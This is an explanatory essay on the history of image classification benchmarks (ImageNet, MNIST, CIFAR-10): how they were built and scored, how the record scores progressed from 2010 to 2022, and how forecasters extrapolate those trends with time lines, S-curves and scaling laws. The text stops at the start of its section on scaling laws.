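# The pace of progress on image classification benchmarks and what it shows about forecasting AI capability

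## Image classification benchmarks and how to read their scores

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "whippet" or "container ship". Computer vision researchers have long used the task to compare methods because it is easy to define and score. Between 2010 and about 2022, the best scores on the standard tests rose from modest to nearly as high as the tests' imperfect answer keys allow. People who forecast AI progress have since studied this rise to ask whether anyone could have predicted it and what it meant.

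A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems built years apart. To make one for image classification, researchers collect pictures, give each a label (the recorded right answer), and divide them into training images and test images. Developers use the training images and their labels to adjust the numbers inside a program until its outputs match the labels as well as possible. The program then names a category for every test image, and its accuracy is the share of those answers that match the recorded labels. The test images are kept out of training because a large enough program could store the training pictures along with their answers, score 100% on them, and still fail on every new picture.

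### Three datasets

MNIST, the oldest of the three benchmarks that matter most here, consists of handwritten digits. Its history shows how much care it can take to divide data into training and test sets. The US standards agency NIST had collected digits from Census Bureau employees for training and from high-school students for testing, but the employees' digits were much cleaner. A score would have depended on who wrote the digits in each set as well as on the method. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that they therefore mixed the two groups' digits in equal parts and made sure that no writer appeared in both the training set and the test set.

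CIFAR-10 consists of very small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Krizhevsky and two colleagues took the pictures from a collection of 80 million tiny images and made sure the classes did not overlap. For example, neither the automobile class nor the truck class includes pickup trucks, which could fit either.

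ImageNet is far larger. By 2014 the full collection held about 14 million photographs in 21,841 categories, but "ImageNet" as a benchmark means the 1,000-category set from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), a competition held every year from 2010 to 2017. The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and the organisers chose the 1,000 so that none contains another. Some are very specific, such as the 120 dog breeds included since 2012.

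| Benchmark | Pictures | Classes | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | grey digits, 28 × 28 pixels | 10 | 60,000 | none | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 50,000 | none | 10,000 |
| ImageNet (2012 version) | full-resolution photographs | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

The validation images are a third portion, with public labels, on which developers can check their work before they submit anything.

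*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, describes how the organisers collected and labelled more than a million photographs, too many for a small group of annotators. They sent each category's name and synonyms to several image search engines, and translated the queries into languages such as Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to find more varied pictures. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw batches of candidate pictures next to a definition of the category and marked the ones that contained it. Several workers voted on each picture, and the organisers included it only if a convincing majority agreed. The number of votes needed depended on the category, so a picture of a supposed Burmese cat might need five voters, more than a picture of a supposed cat.

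The workers who labeled the images were asked only whether a picture showed a particular thing, such as a whippet, and not what else was in it. Each image has one label even if it shows several things from the list of categories, and some of the labels are wrong.

The benchmark's organisers also changed 321 of its 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, after which the list settled. A comparison between a 2010 score and a 2012 score is therefore slightly imprecise, because the two programs were tested on somewhat different categories.

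### Top-1 and top-5

Giving each image a single label creates a problem for scoring when the image shows more than one object. Russakovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a strawberry and an apple whose recorded label is "strawberry". A model usually ranks the classes by producing a number for each one, higher for classes that fit the picture better. Suppose the ranking begins apple, strawberry, pomegranate, fig, orange. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess, so the answer is wrong even though the picture contains an apple. Top-5 accuracy counts the answer as right because the recorded label is among the first five guesses.

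The competition's formula puts this in one line. Let *dᵢⱼ* be 0 if guess *j* for image *i* equals the recorded label, and 1 if it does not. Over *N* test images,

top-5 error = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ minⱼ *dᵢⱼ*, with *j* running from 1 to 5.

The minimum is 0 if any of the five guesses matches. Top-1 error counts only the first guess, so *j* takes only the value 1. The organisers also tried a third measure, which penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the competition used only top-5 error.

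Top-1 and top-5 scores may rank models in the same order, but the numbers are far apart. The conference abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) gives AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 competition, a top-1 error of 39.7% and a top-5 error of 18.9% on the same 2010 test images. Later papers often report top-1, which makes it easy to compare mismatched scores. AlexNet's winning entry had a top-5 accuracy of 83.6%, while *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) reports a top-1 accuracy of 88.55% for a record-level model. Comparing those two figures directly makes the progress over those eight years look much smaller than it was.

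### Accuracy points and errors

The error rate is 100% minus the accuracy. The two carry the same information, but they give very different impressions of progress when scores are high. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% cuts the mistakes from 5,000 to 2,500, and a rise from 98% to 99% cuts them from 1,000 to 500. Both halve the errors, although the first is a gain of five percentage points and the second a gain of one. A rise from 50% to 55% is also five points, but it removes only a tenth of the errors.

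A forecaster who draws a line through past scores has to choose a scale for them. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* argues against plain percentages because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is probably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. It suggests using the logarithm of the error rate, on which every halving is a step of the same size, or the reciprocal. The choice matters, because AlexNet's result amounts to three years of progress at the earlier rate on the plain scale, four on the logarithmic scale and six on the reciprocal. With only two earlier competitions to go on, nobody can tell from the data which scale is right.

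Error rates on MNIST have fallen so low that the last gains amount to a small number of images. The results that LeCun and colleagues collected run from 12.0% error for a simple linear classifier down to 0.23%, which is less than twelve points of accuracy but nearly six halvings of the error. On the 10,000 test digits, going from 0.35% to 0.23% means making 23 mistakes instead of 35. If someone drew a fresh set of 10,000 digits, chance alone would typically move a count of 35 up or down by about six. The error also can't keep halving indefinitely, because even a perfect model would be marked wrong on every mislabeled image.

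Even specialist publications mix up accuracy and error rate. AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, reports that the ImageNet top-5 "error rate" improved from around 85% in 2013 to almost 99% in 2020, but those figures are accuracies.

### Why one model can have two scores

Published sources give AlexNet's top-5 error as either 16.4% or 15.3%, and both figures are correct. Russakovsky and colleagues report 16.4% as the team's best result using only the competition's training images, and 15.3% for entries that also trained on extra images from a larger ImageNet release of autumn 2011. On 100,000 test images, the difference is about 1,100 images.

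Extra data is only part of the difference, though. The team averaged the outputs of five networks to get 16.4%, and of seven networks, two of which had trained on the additional pictures, to get 15.3%. A group of networks combined this way, called an ensemble, usually makes fewer errors than its individual members, because separately trained networks make somewhat different mistakes and averaging smooths some of them out. On MNIST, the error was 0.35% for one large network, 0.27% for an ensemble of seven and 0.23% for an ensemble of 35, although the ensembles also used a different way of preparing the digits. Getting one answer from the largest ensemble requires training and running all 35 networks.

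The 16.4% figure is the right one for comparison with rivals who used only the competition's images, and AI Impacts uses it. From 2014, the organisers had separate tracks for entries with and without outside data. Any chart of records over time should also separate them, because a jump in a combined line may only reflect the arrival of a competitor with a larger private collection of photographs.

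A third source of disagreement is the choice of images. ImageNet's validation labels are public, but the organisers have kept the test labels private since 2011, so entrants had to send their predictions to a server for marking. Developers who try many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on the validation images tend to get an inflated score on them, because that version did best partly by luck. Later papers still often report validation results, including the 88.55% above.

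Sometimes two documents simply give different figures for the same result. For AlexNet on the 2010 test images, the abstract on the conference website gives the 39.7% and 18.9% quoted earlier, while the paper itself gives 37.5% and 17.0%.

### The models and what goes into them

A convolutional network applies the same small grids of learned numbers, called filters, at every position in an image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, wherever that pattern occurs. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output, and so on, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated arrangements. The final layers compute a score for each class. AlexNet had five convolutional layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters.

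A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and processes them much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. An image 224 pixels wide and high gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The model converts each patch into a list of numbers and adds information about its position. Each layer then updates every patch using information from all the others, an operation called self-attention. The model has little built-in knowledge of the two-dimensional layout of images, so it has to learn this from examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this hurts accuracy when examples are scarce. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong measures against overfitting, their models scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million training images, their models matched or beat the convolutional networks.

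Pretraining means training a model on a large collection of images before adapting it to the benchmark. To adapt it, developers replace the final layer, which is tied to the old list of classes, and continue training on the benchmark's own images, a stage called fine-tuning. The choice of collection affects the score. One of Dosovitskiy and colleagues' models reached 85.30% on ImageNet after pretraining on a public set of 14 million images, and 87.76% after pretraining on about 300 million images from a private Google set. With the same design and test, the model made about a sixth fewer errors after pretraining on the larger set.

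Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that the training compute of 123 notable systems of all kinds doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022, compared with roughly every 20 months before that. Many papers report chip time instead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' largest model took about 2,500 core-days (processor cores multiplied by days) on Google's TPUv3 chips to reach 88.55%, while Noisy Student, the previous record holder, took 12,300 to reach 88.4%. The two look almost identical on a leaderboard despite this difference in chip time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the new design may not account for the whole difference, because the training schedule and other settings also affect how much compute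 is needed.

### What a forecaster wants to know

One question forecasters ask about these benchmarks is what score the best model will reach by a given date. The question is well defined only if it specifies the dataset, the scoring rule, the set of images, and whether extra data and ensembles count. Without these details, "ImageNet accuracy at the end of next year" could refer to half a dozen different numbers. If the forecast specifies them, anyone can check it against the published results when the date arrives.

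A model that correctly names 90% of ImageNet's photographs has shown that it can sort pictures from search engines into 1,000 categories. The percentage alone does not show whether it can also sort somebody's holiday pictures or find a tumour on a scan. Sevilla and colleagues open their paper by asking how much better computer vision will be in a decade and which jobs people will be able to automate. A good forecast of benchmark scores may help answer the second question, but only with separate evidence that connects the scores to those jobs.

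## The record from 2010 to today: how high scores rose and how soon each model was replaced

Between the first ImageNet competition in 2010 and the last in 2017, the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% to 2.25%. Researchers then competed mainly on top-1 accuracy, where the best published score rose from 86.4% in June 2019 to 91.0% in May 2022 and has barely moved since. Most record-holding models were overtaken in less than a year, and a few within weeks.

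When people say that one model "replaced" another, they can mean three different events. Someone may publish a higher score, sometimes with the same network trained slightly differently. Researchers may abandon a whole design family, such as convolutional networks, for another. Or they may lose interest in the benchmark, and then the last record can stand for years because hardly anyone is trying to beat it. On ImageNet these events came at different times, so a forecaster who confuses them will misjudge how fast the field was moving.

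### The competition winners

Russakovsky and colleagues list the winning error rates up to 2014. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) and ImageNet's results page for 2016 give the later ones. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, the organisers' closing slides by Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), gives the number of entries each year across all of the competition's tasks. Every score below belongs to a team that trained only on the competition's own images.

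| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Errors removed since the year before | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | 35 |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 9% | 15 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% | 29 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% | 81 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 43% | 123 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 46% | 157 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 16% | 172 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 25% | 115 |

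The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. The first used formulas written by engineers to describe small patches of a photograph, for example by the directions in which brightness changed, and summarised them as one long list of numbers. In the second, a simple classifier learned how much weight to give each number for each category. XRCE, a Xerox research team, won in 2011 with longer and more detailed summaries, but its program still learned only in the second stage. Its gain of 2.4 points over the 2010 winner is hard to interpret because the organisers had replaced nearly a third of the categories since 2010.

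AlexNet learned both stages from the photographs. Its filters started as random numbers, and training adjusted them together with the final classifier, so nobody had to decide in advance which patterns were worth describing. Convolutional networks already existed before 2012, but AlexNet was unusually large, and the team trained it on graphics processors, which made the computation practical.

In the official ImageNet (2012) results, AlexNet made about 9,750 fewer mistakes on the 100,000 test images than the runner-up, a team called ISI, which had an error of 26.2%. ISI submitted several versions of its system that combined the same kinds of hand-written description in different ways, and the best four had errors between 26.2% and 27.0%. These changes made less than a point of difference, compared with nearly ten points from learning the descriptions, as AlexNet did. ISI also did slightly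 worse than the 2011 winner. This is weak evidence because the organisers had changed 90 more categories, but it fits the idea that the older approach had little room left to improve.

Researchers quickly switched to deep convolutional networks. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used them, and total entries rose from 29 to 81. AlexNet is the clearest case on ImageNet of a new record and a new design family arriving together. Every later winner of the competition was also a convolutional network, so the five records after AlexNet's came from variations within one family.

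Clarifai, the 2013 winner, averaged several large networks and chose their designs using a technique that showed which patterns each layer responded to. GoogLeNet, from Google, applied filters of several sizes side by side in each module and joined the results, so that one layer could pick up both small and large details. It reduced the computation needed by first compressing the data with very small filters. Oxford's VGG, the runner-up in 2014, used a simpler design with up to 19 layers of small filters and had an error of 7.3%.

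With 100,000 test images, the organisers could be confident that GoogLeNet really was better than VGG. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the images many times and estimated, with 99.9% confidence, that GoogLeNet's error lay between 6.40% and 6.92% and VGG's between 7.05% and 7.60%, ranges that do not overlap.

ResNet, which Microsoft researchers built in 2015, solved a problem that had stopped people from simply adding more layers. Beyond a certain depth, plain networks got worse even on their own training images. In a ResNet, a block of layers takes an input *x* and outputs

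*x* + *F*(*x*),

where *F*(*x*) is a correction that the block has learned. A block with nothing useful to add can keep *F*(*x*) near zero and pass its input along unchanged. This let the team train networks with 152 layers, against 22 in GoogLeNet, and their error was the first winning one below the roughly 5% often quoted for a trained person.

The 2016 winner, Trimps-Soushen, was a team from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security. It combined several existing kinds of network into an ensemble but introduced no comparable idea. The 2017 winning team used a new component, a block that *Squeeze and Excitation Networks* (Hu, 2018) describes. Each filter in a layer produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. The block averages each channel to a single number, feeds those numbers into a small network that sets a weight for every channel, and multiplies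 the channels by their weights. The network can therefore strengthen the output of some filters and weaken that of others depending on the picture. Developers could add the block to existing designs with little extra computation.

AlexNet made the largest gain in the table in percentage points, at 9.4, but GoogLeNet and ResNet each removed a larger share of errors. The competition's history looks like one big jump in 2012 followed by refinement only if progress is measured in percentage points.

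### How quickly a winning score became ordinary

Each record in the table seems to last a year because the organisers published results once a year, but researchers also published in between. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (Shakirov, 2016) cites an ensemble that reached a top-5 error of 3.08% before the 2016 competition, so ResNet's record of 3.57% lasted only months.

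Shakirov's table of yearly best scores mixes results obtained under different rules. The figures for 2012 (15.31%) and 2013 (11.20%) come from entries trained with extra images, while those for other years come from entries trained without them. This makes the fall in error from 2011 to 2012 about one percentage point larger than it was among entries trained without extra images.

In the 2016 competition, ten teams beat the score that won in 2015. One team, SamExynos, had a single network with an error of 3.61%, almost as good as the previous year's winning ensemble. Trimps-Soushen came first with 2.991%, followed by the teams ResNeXt with 3.031% and CU-DeepLink with 3.042%. The gap between first and second was 40 images out of 100,000. Chance alone would typically move either score by about 50 images on a new sample of the same size, so the order of the leading teams meant little.

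The 2017 results were more spread out, at 2.25%, 2.48%, 2.74% and 2.96% for the first four teams. Outside data did little for competitors then. Two of those teams entered the separate track that allowed it, where one improved from 2.74% to 2.71% and the other worsened from 2.96% to 3.00%. Both finished well behind the winner, which had used only the supplied images. These figures gave forecasters in 2017 no reason to expect that huge outside collections would soon produce most of the records.

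The organisers had already decided to end the competition. The page for their July 2017 workshop, ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), announced the last of the ImageNet competitions and emphasised open questions. *Introduction to Computer Vision* attributes the decision to the low error and describes the classification contest's job as essentially done. That may have been true of the yearly competition, where entries had dropped from 172 to 115, but researchers kept setting records on the same 1,000 categories for another five years.

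### The top-1 records after the competition

The later records form a separate series, in which teams reported top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images and nearly all the leaders trained on extra data. Two models help connect this series to the earlier one. CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1K*, a current leaderboard, lists a top-1 accuracy of 78.6% for a single 152-layer ResNet, the deepest design in the 2015 winning entry. OpenCodePapers, which preserves an older leaderboard, gives both measures for Florence, a Microsoft model from November 2021, at 90.05% for top-1 and 99.02% for top-5. By then top-5 scores were almost too high to distinguish good models, while about one in ten top-1 answers was still marked wrong.

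The archived leaderboard dates each score by the day its paper first appeared online, which can be too early because researchers often add better results when they revise their papers. For example, it dates Noisy Student's 88.4% to 11 November 2019, but the first version of *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reported 87.4%. The higher figure appeared in the revision of 7 January 2020.

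The error is larger for *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), which the archive credits with 90.2% in March 2020. That score came in a revision of January 2021, which compares it with the vision transformer that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in October 2020. The version of April 2020 reported only 86.9%, which was below the record at the time. In February 2020, Li (2020), in *Google Brain & CMU Semi-Supervised 'Noisy Student' Achieves 88.4% Top-1 Accuracy on ImageNet*, quoted Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the AlphaStar project, as hoping to see 90% that year. By the archive's dates, the field reached 90% within weeks, but by the corrected dates it did so a few days after the year ended.

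The table below uses the corrected dates for those two papers and the archive's dates for the rest, except for ViT-G/14, a large vision transformer from 2021. The archive omits ViT-G/14's score, so the score in the table comes from CodeSOTA.

| Date | Model | Top-1 accuracy | Gain over the row above | Time to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | FixResNeXt-101 | 86.4% | – | 5 months |
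| November 2019 | Noisy Student, first version | 87.4% | 1.0 points | 6 weeks |
| December 2019 | BiT-L | 87.54% | 0.14 | 2 weeks |
| January 2020 | Noisy Student, revised | 88.4% | 0.86 | 10 weeks |
| March 2020 | FixEfficientNet-L2 | 88.5% | 0.1 | 6½ months |
| October 2020 | EfficientNet-L2 with SAM | 88.61% | 0.11 | 3 months |
| January 2021 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 90.2% | 1.59 | under a year |
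| 2021 | ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 0.25 | at most 14 months |
| March 2022 | Model soup of ViT-G/14 networks | 90.94% | 0.49 | 8 weeks |
| May 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | 0.06 | still first in April 2026 |

The seven records with a known start and end lasted a median of ten weeks. The leaderboards could easily have missed other records, in which case the real lifetimes were shorter and the gains smaller.

Three of the rows account for three-quarters of the total 4.6-point rise, and all three come from closely related methods. In Noisy Student, researchers train a network, the teacher, on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The teacher then predicts labels for a vast collection of unlabelled photographs. The researchers train a second network, the student, on both sets, and make its task harder by distorting the pictures and randomly switching off parts of the network. Li explains that neither change is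 applied to the teacher while it predicts labels, so that the labels are as accurate as possible. The student can then be used as the teacher for another round.

Meta Pseudo Labels keeps adjusting the teacher as well. After the student learns from a batch of guessed labels, the program tests the student on correctly labelled photographs and changes the teacher so that its next guesses are more helpful. *Meta Pseudo Labels* reports that EfficientNet-L2 trained this way scored 1.8 points higher than the same network trained with Noisy Student and one other improvement. The researchers used 300 million photographs from Google's private collection, without the labels that came with them.

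Several of the smaller gains also came from changes in training. The usual way of cropping training pictures makes objects look larger than they do at test time, and FixResNeXt and FixEfficientNet correct this with a short extra round of training at the test resolution. SAM is a training procedure that searches for network weights that can change slightly with little harm, since networks with such weights tend to do better on new pictures.

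To make a model soup, developers fine-tune several copies of one pretrained network in different ways, then average the copies' parameters into a single network. Unlike an ensemble, the soup takes no more computation to run than one of the copies. CoCa is a model with 2.1 billion parameters. Its developers trained it to match pictures with their accompanying text and to write captions for them, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet.

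Some of these gains are tiny. CoCa's lead over the best model soup in the table is 30 images out of 50,000. On 50,000 new photographs of the same kind, a score near 91% would typically shift by about 64 images. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because two models tested on the same photographs share many of their mistakes, but a lead this small is still poor evidence that one method is better than the other.

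The archive lists a second model soup, made from a different network, at 90.98%, also dated March 2022. That date may be wrong in the same way as the others, since it is the day the paper first appeared. The date matters little, because the two soups' scores differ by 20 images.

These leaders needed outside data to score higher than a developer could with ImageNet alone. The archive includes two models from a 2022 paper on a design called MOAT. The larger one, pretrained on the wider ImageNet collection, reached 89.1%. The smaller one, marked as using only the 1,000-category images, reached 86.7%, which is close to the overall record three years earlier. The difference in size explains part of the gap between them.

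### When a new design family did not bring a new record

Unlike the switch to convolutional networks in 2012, the switch from them to vision transformers did not begin with a record score. In the archive, the best transformer from Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 88.55%, just below the 88.61% of a convolutional network trained with SAM. The transformer was attractive because it needed less chip time. Three months later, a convolutional network trained with Meta Pseudo Labels raised the record to 90.2%. Transformers took the lead later in 2021, when ViT-G/14 reached 90.45%.

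Someone who followed only the record would therefore have missed the most important new design of 2020, or seen it arrive and then appear to lose. Convolutional networks were still competitive on this benchmark two years after the transformer arrived. In November 2022, InternImage-H, a convolutional network whose filters can change shape to fit the picture, scored 89.6%, 1.4 points behind CoCa. By contrast, AlexNet's rivals were almost ten points behind it when the results were announced.

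### What happened after 91%

CodeSOTA still ranked CoCa first when it collected its figures in April 2026. That would make the record almost four years old, after a decade in which few records lasted more than a year. Researchers probably turned to other work because they had less to gain from another tenth of a point, particularly since some of the remaining "mistakes" are errors in the labels. This seems more likely than vision research suddenly becoming much harder. CodeSOTA also marks ImageNet as saturated.

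Higher scores have been claimed for BASIC-L, a network trained with an optimiser named Lion, and for a model called OmniVec, but CodeSOTA lists neither. The archive lists OmniVec's successor, OmniVec2, at 89.3%, which is below CoCa and gives some reason for caution about the earlier model's claim. Their absence from CodeSOTA is not strong evidence against the claims, because its table has only 22 models and omits even Meta Pseudo Labels. A reasonable forecaster would put the best score at 91.0% or slightly higher, and would not treat the lack of a later entry as proof that nobody had made progress.

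The uncertainty is partly due to the loss of the main record-keeper, Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their code and ranked the reported results. According to Coursera, it had 1,500 leaderboards covering more than 1,000 tasks. In early July 2025 users began to see garbled text and error pages, and HyperAI reports that their questions went unanswered for weeks. On 25 July Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, said that the site had closed the day before. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* names Meta, the site's owner, as responsible and notes that the live rankings disappeared, along with the service that let other programs read them.

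The old data survives in the archived table, but the table no longer receives new results. Several people are working on replacements. CodeSOTA presents itself as one, so it has a stake in how people see the closure. Niels, who works on Hugging Face's open-source team, wrote on the forum Hacker News that he was reviving the site. He uses AI agents to read papers and build leaderboards automatically, and for now he checks the results himself. Hugging Face hosts a mirror of the revived version.

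A forecaster should check any data taken from these successors against the papers. CodeSOTA gives "2026" as the year for every model in its ImageNet table, apparently because it collected the data then. A trend fitted to that column would put the original ResNet-50, at 76.15%, and CoCa, at 91.0%, in the same year. CodeSOTA also grades the reliability of each score, and the first two models on the list, CoCa and ViT-G/14, have only its "vendor" grade. The highest score it marks as verified is 90.056%, for EVA-02-L.

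### How long the benchmarks lasted

ImageNet lasted seven years if we count only the competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, or twelve if we count up to the last clear record, in May 2022. MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, appeared in 1998, and the lowest error in LeCun and colleagues' list, 0.23%, came fourteen years later, in 2012, although most people would consider recognizing digits much easier than ImageNet's task.

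CodeSOTA dates CIFAR-10 to 2009 and argues that AlexNet's win in 2012 effectively ended its time as the leading benchmark. CIFAR-10 lost that position because graphics processors had made a larger and more realistic test practical, so its three years in the lead are weak evidence of how quickly programs mastered it. Programs still made many mistakes on it at that point, and researchers kept reporting scores on it long afterwards.

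These spans are only loosely comparable with those of newer tests such as ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, mainly because the scores start at different levels. ImageNet's organisers chose categories and photographs without looking for ones that programs got wrong, and the first winner already had the right label among its five guesses 71.8% of the time. The newer tests were designed to contain problems that existing models could rarely solve. Their scores therefore start near zero, and one new ability may let a model solve many of the problems at once.

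Scores also arrive on different schedules. During the competition years, ImageNet entrants waited for an annual results day, while a developer can now run a new model on an existing test as soon as the model is ready. Some test sets also change after launch, as ImageNet's list of categories did in 2011 and 2012, so the first and last scores may not refer to the same questions. If a newer benchmark lasts two years where ImageNet lasted seven, faster progress may explain some of the difference, but one cannot tell how much from the two numbers alone.

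## Extrapolating the curve: time trends, scaling laws and combined indices

The simplest way to forecast a benchmark score is to plot past records against time and extend the trend line. On ImageNet, a forecast made this way in 2011 would have badly underestimated progress, and one made in 2015 would have somewhat overestimated it. Researchers have since plotted error against the size of the model or its training set, which gives much smoother curves. They have also combined many benchmarks into a single scale that can still measure progress after any one test saturates.

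### Was AlexNet a break from the trend?

AI Impacts measures a technological jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Its test of AlexNet needs only the best top-5 errors of 2010, 2011 and 2012, which were 28.2%, 25.8% and 16.4%.

On the plain scale, the error fell by 2.4 points in the first year and by 9.4 points in the second. At 2.4 points a year, a fall of 9.4 points takes 3.9 years. One year had really passed, so AlexNet came about three years early. The same steps work on the other two scales:

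| Scale | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Years of earlier progress | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in % | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 / error | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

These round to AI Impacts' figures of three, four and six years. The group was looking for jumps of more than ten years, so AlexNet falls below the threshold on every scale.

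Two points can't show which scale is right, because they lie on a straight line whatever the scale. A third year of ordinary progress might not have settled it either. Continued to 2012, the three lines give errors of 23.4%, 23.6% and 23.8%, which differ by less than the errors of the four best versions that the runner-up, ISI, submitted that year. The lines separate only much later. By 2022, the logarithmic line gives 9.7% and the reciprocal line 13.3%, while the plain line has fallen below zero, which is impossible for an error rate.

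The result also depends heavily on the small change in the winning error rate between 2010 and 2011, when the organisers replaced nearly a third of the categories. If the 2011 winner's error had been one point higher, at 26.8%, AlexNet would have been more than six years ahead of the trend on the plain scale and nearly twelve on the reciprocal one, enough to pass AI Impacts' threshold. If it had been one point lower, AlexNet would have been only a year and a half ahead on the plain scale. AlexNet was clearly ahead of the trend, but we can't say with much confidence by how many years.

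### Two forecasts worked by hand

On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means that the error shrinks by the same factor every year. From 2010 to 2011 the factor was 25.8 / 28.2 = 0.915, or about 9% fewer errors. Continuing for another four years gives

28.2% × 0.915⁵ ≈ 18% in 2015.

The 2015 winner, ResNet, had an error of 3.57%, about a fifth of the forecast. The forecast line does not reach that error until 2033. Using another scale would not have helped much, since lines fitted to the plain error rate and to its reciprocal give about 16% and 19% for 2015.

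Now suppose a forecaster starts again after ResNet's win, having seen the error fall from 15.3% in 2012 to 3.57% in 2015. That is a factor of 0.616 a year, or 38% fewer errors, and two more years at this rate give

3.57% × 0.616² ≈ 1.35% in 2017.

The winner that year had an error rate of 2.25%, or about 900 more mistakes than forecast on the 100,000 test images. The 15.3% figure comes from the AlexNet entry that used extra training images. Starting from the comparable 16.4% lowers the forecast to 1.29%, which makes the miss slightly larger.

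| Results used | Yearly fall in error | Forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 and 2011 | 9% | 18% in 2015 | 3.57% |
| 2012 and 2015 | 38% | 1.35% in 2017 | 2.25% |
| All six winners, 2010 to 2015 | 34% | 1.84% in 2017 | 2.25% |

The first forecast missed the breakthrough because it extrapolated from programs that used hand-designed image features, and their scores couldn't show how well networks that learned their own features would do. The second relied on the years when the new method produced its largest gains, so it didn't predict the slowdown.

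The last row of the table comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of all six winning errors. It does better than the line from 2012 and 2015, and its forecast for 2016, 2.8%, is close to the actual 2.99%. This may be luck, since the line is less steep only because it includes two years of older programs, which had little bearing on how fast ResNet's successors would improve. A long period can be useful because it contains both lulls and breakthroughs, as the future probably will, but six years with only one breakthrough like AlexNet provide very little evidence about how often to expect another.

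### S-curves and the assumed ceiling

Accuracy can't rise above 100%, and on a test with faulty labels the practical limit is lower. Forecasters often allow for this with an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling:

*A*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t₀*)))

Here *A*(*t*) is the accuracy at time *t*, *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the curve's steepness, and *t₀* is the date when accuracy reaches half the ceiling. Rearranging gives ln(*A* / (*L* − *A*)) = *k*(*t* − *t₀*). Once the forecaster has chosen *L*, the left side is a straight line in *t*, so two past records are enough to find *k* and *t₀*.

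The trouble is choosing *L*. Take two ImageNet top-1 records, 86.4% in June 2019 and 90.2% in January 2021, and fit the curve with four different ceilings:

| Assumed ceiling | Forecast for May 2022 | Forecast for April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| 95% | 92.1% | 94.4% |
| 92% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| 91.5% | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| *Actual record* | *91.0%* | *91.1%* |

All four curves pass exactly through both records. Their forecasts for 2022 lie within 1.5 points of each other, but by 2026 they are more than five points apart, and the three lower curves have almost reached the ceilings the forecaster chose. The lowest ceilings look best now, although the two records gave no reason to prefer them. The 2026 column is also a poor test of the curves, because few researchers were still trying to raise the score. Chen and colleagues reported the 91.1% in that column in February 2023,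 in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, for a network trained with the Lion optimiser.

With more records, a forecaster could try to estimate the ceiling from the data, but this works only after the curve has visibly begun to flatten. Before then, a curve with a high ceiling and a late midpoint looks almost the same as one with a low ceiling and an early midpoint.

A forecast can be accurate even if it assumes the wrong limit on performance. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 had assumed that top-5 error could never go below 2%, and that only the part above 2% was shrinking by a constant factor each year. The forecast for 2017 would have been 2.4%, close to the actual 2.25%. But in 2021 Microsoft's Florence model reached a top-5 error of 0.98%. The comparison is inexact because Florence had outside training data and its developers used the validation images, but 2% was evidently not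 the limit of the task.

### Scaling laws

Scores don't improve merely because time passes. They improve partly because developers train larger models on more images with more compute, and a scaling law relates the error to one of these quantities directly. The usual form is a power law with a floor:

*E*(*x*) = *βx^c* + *E∞*

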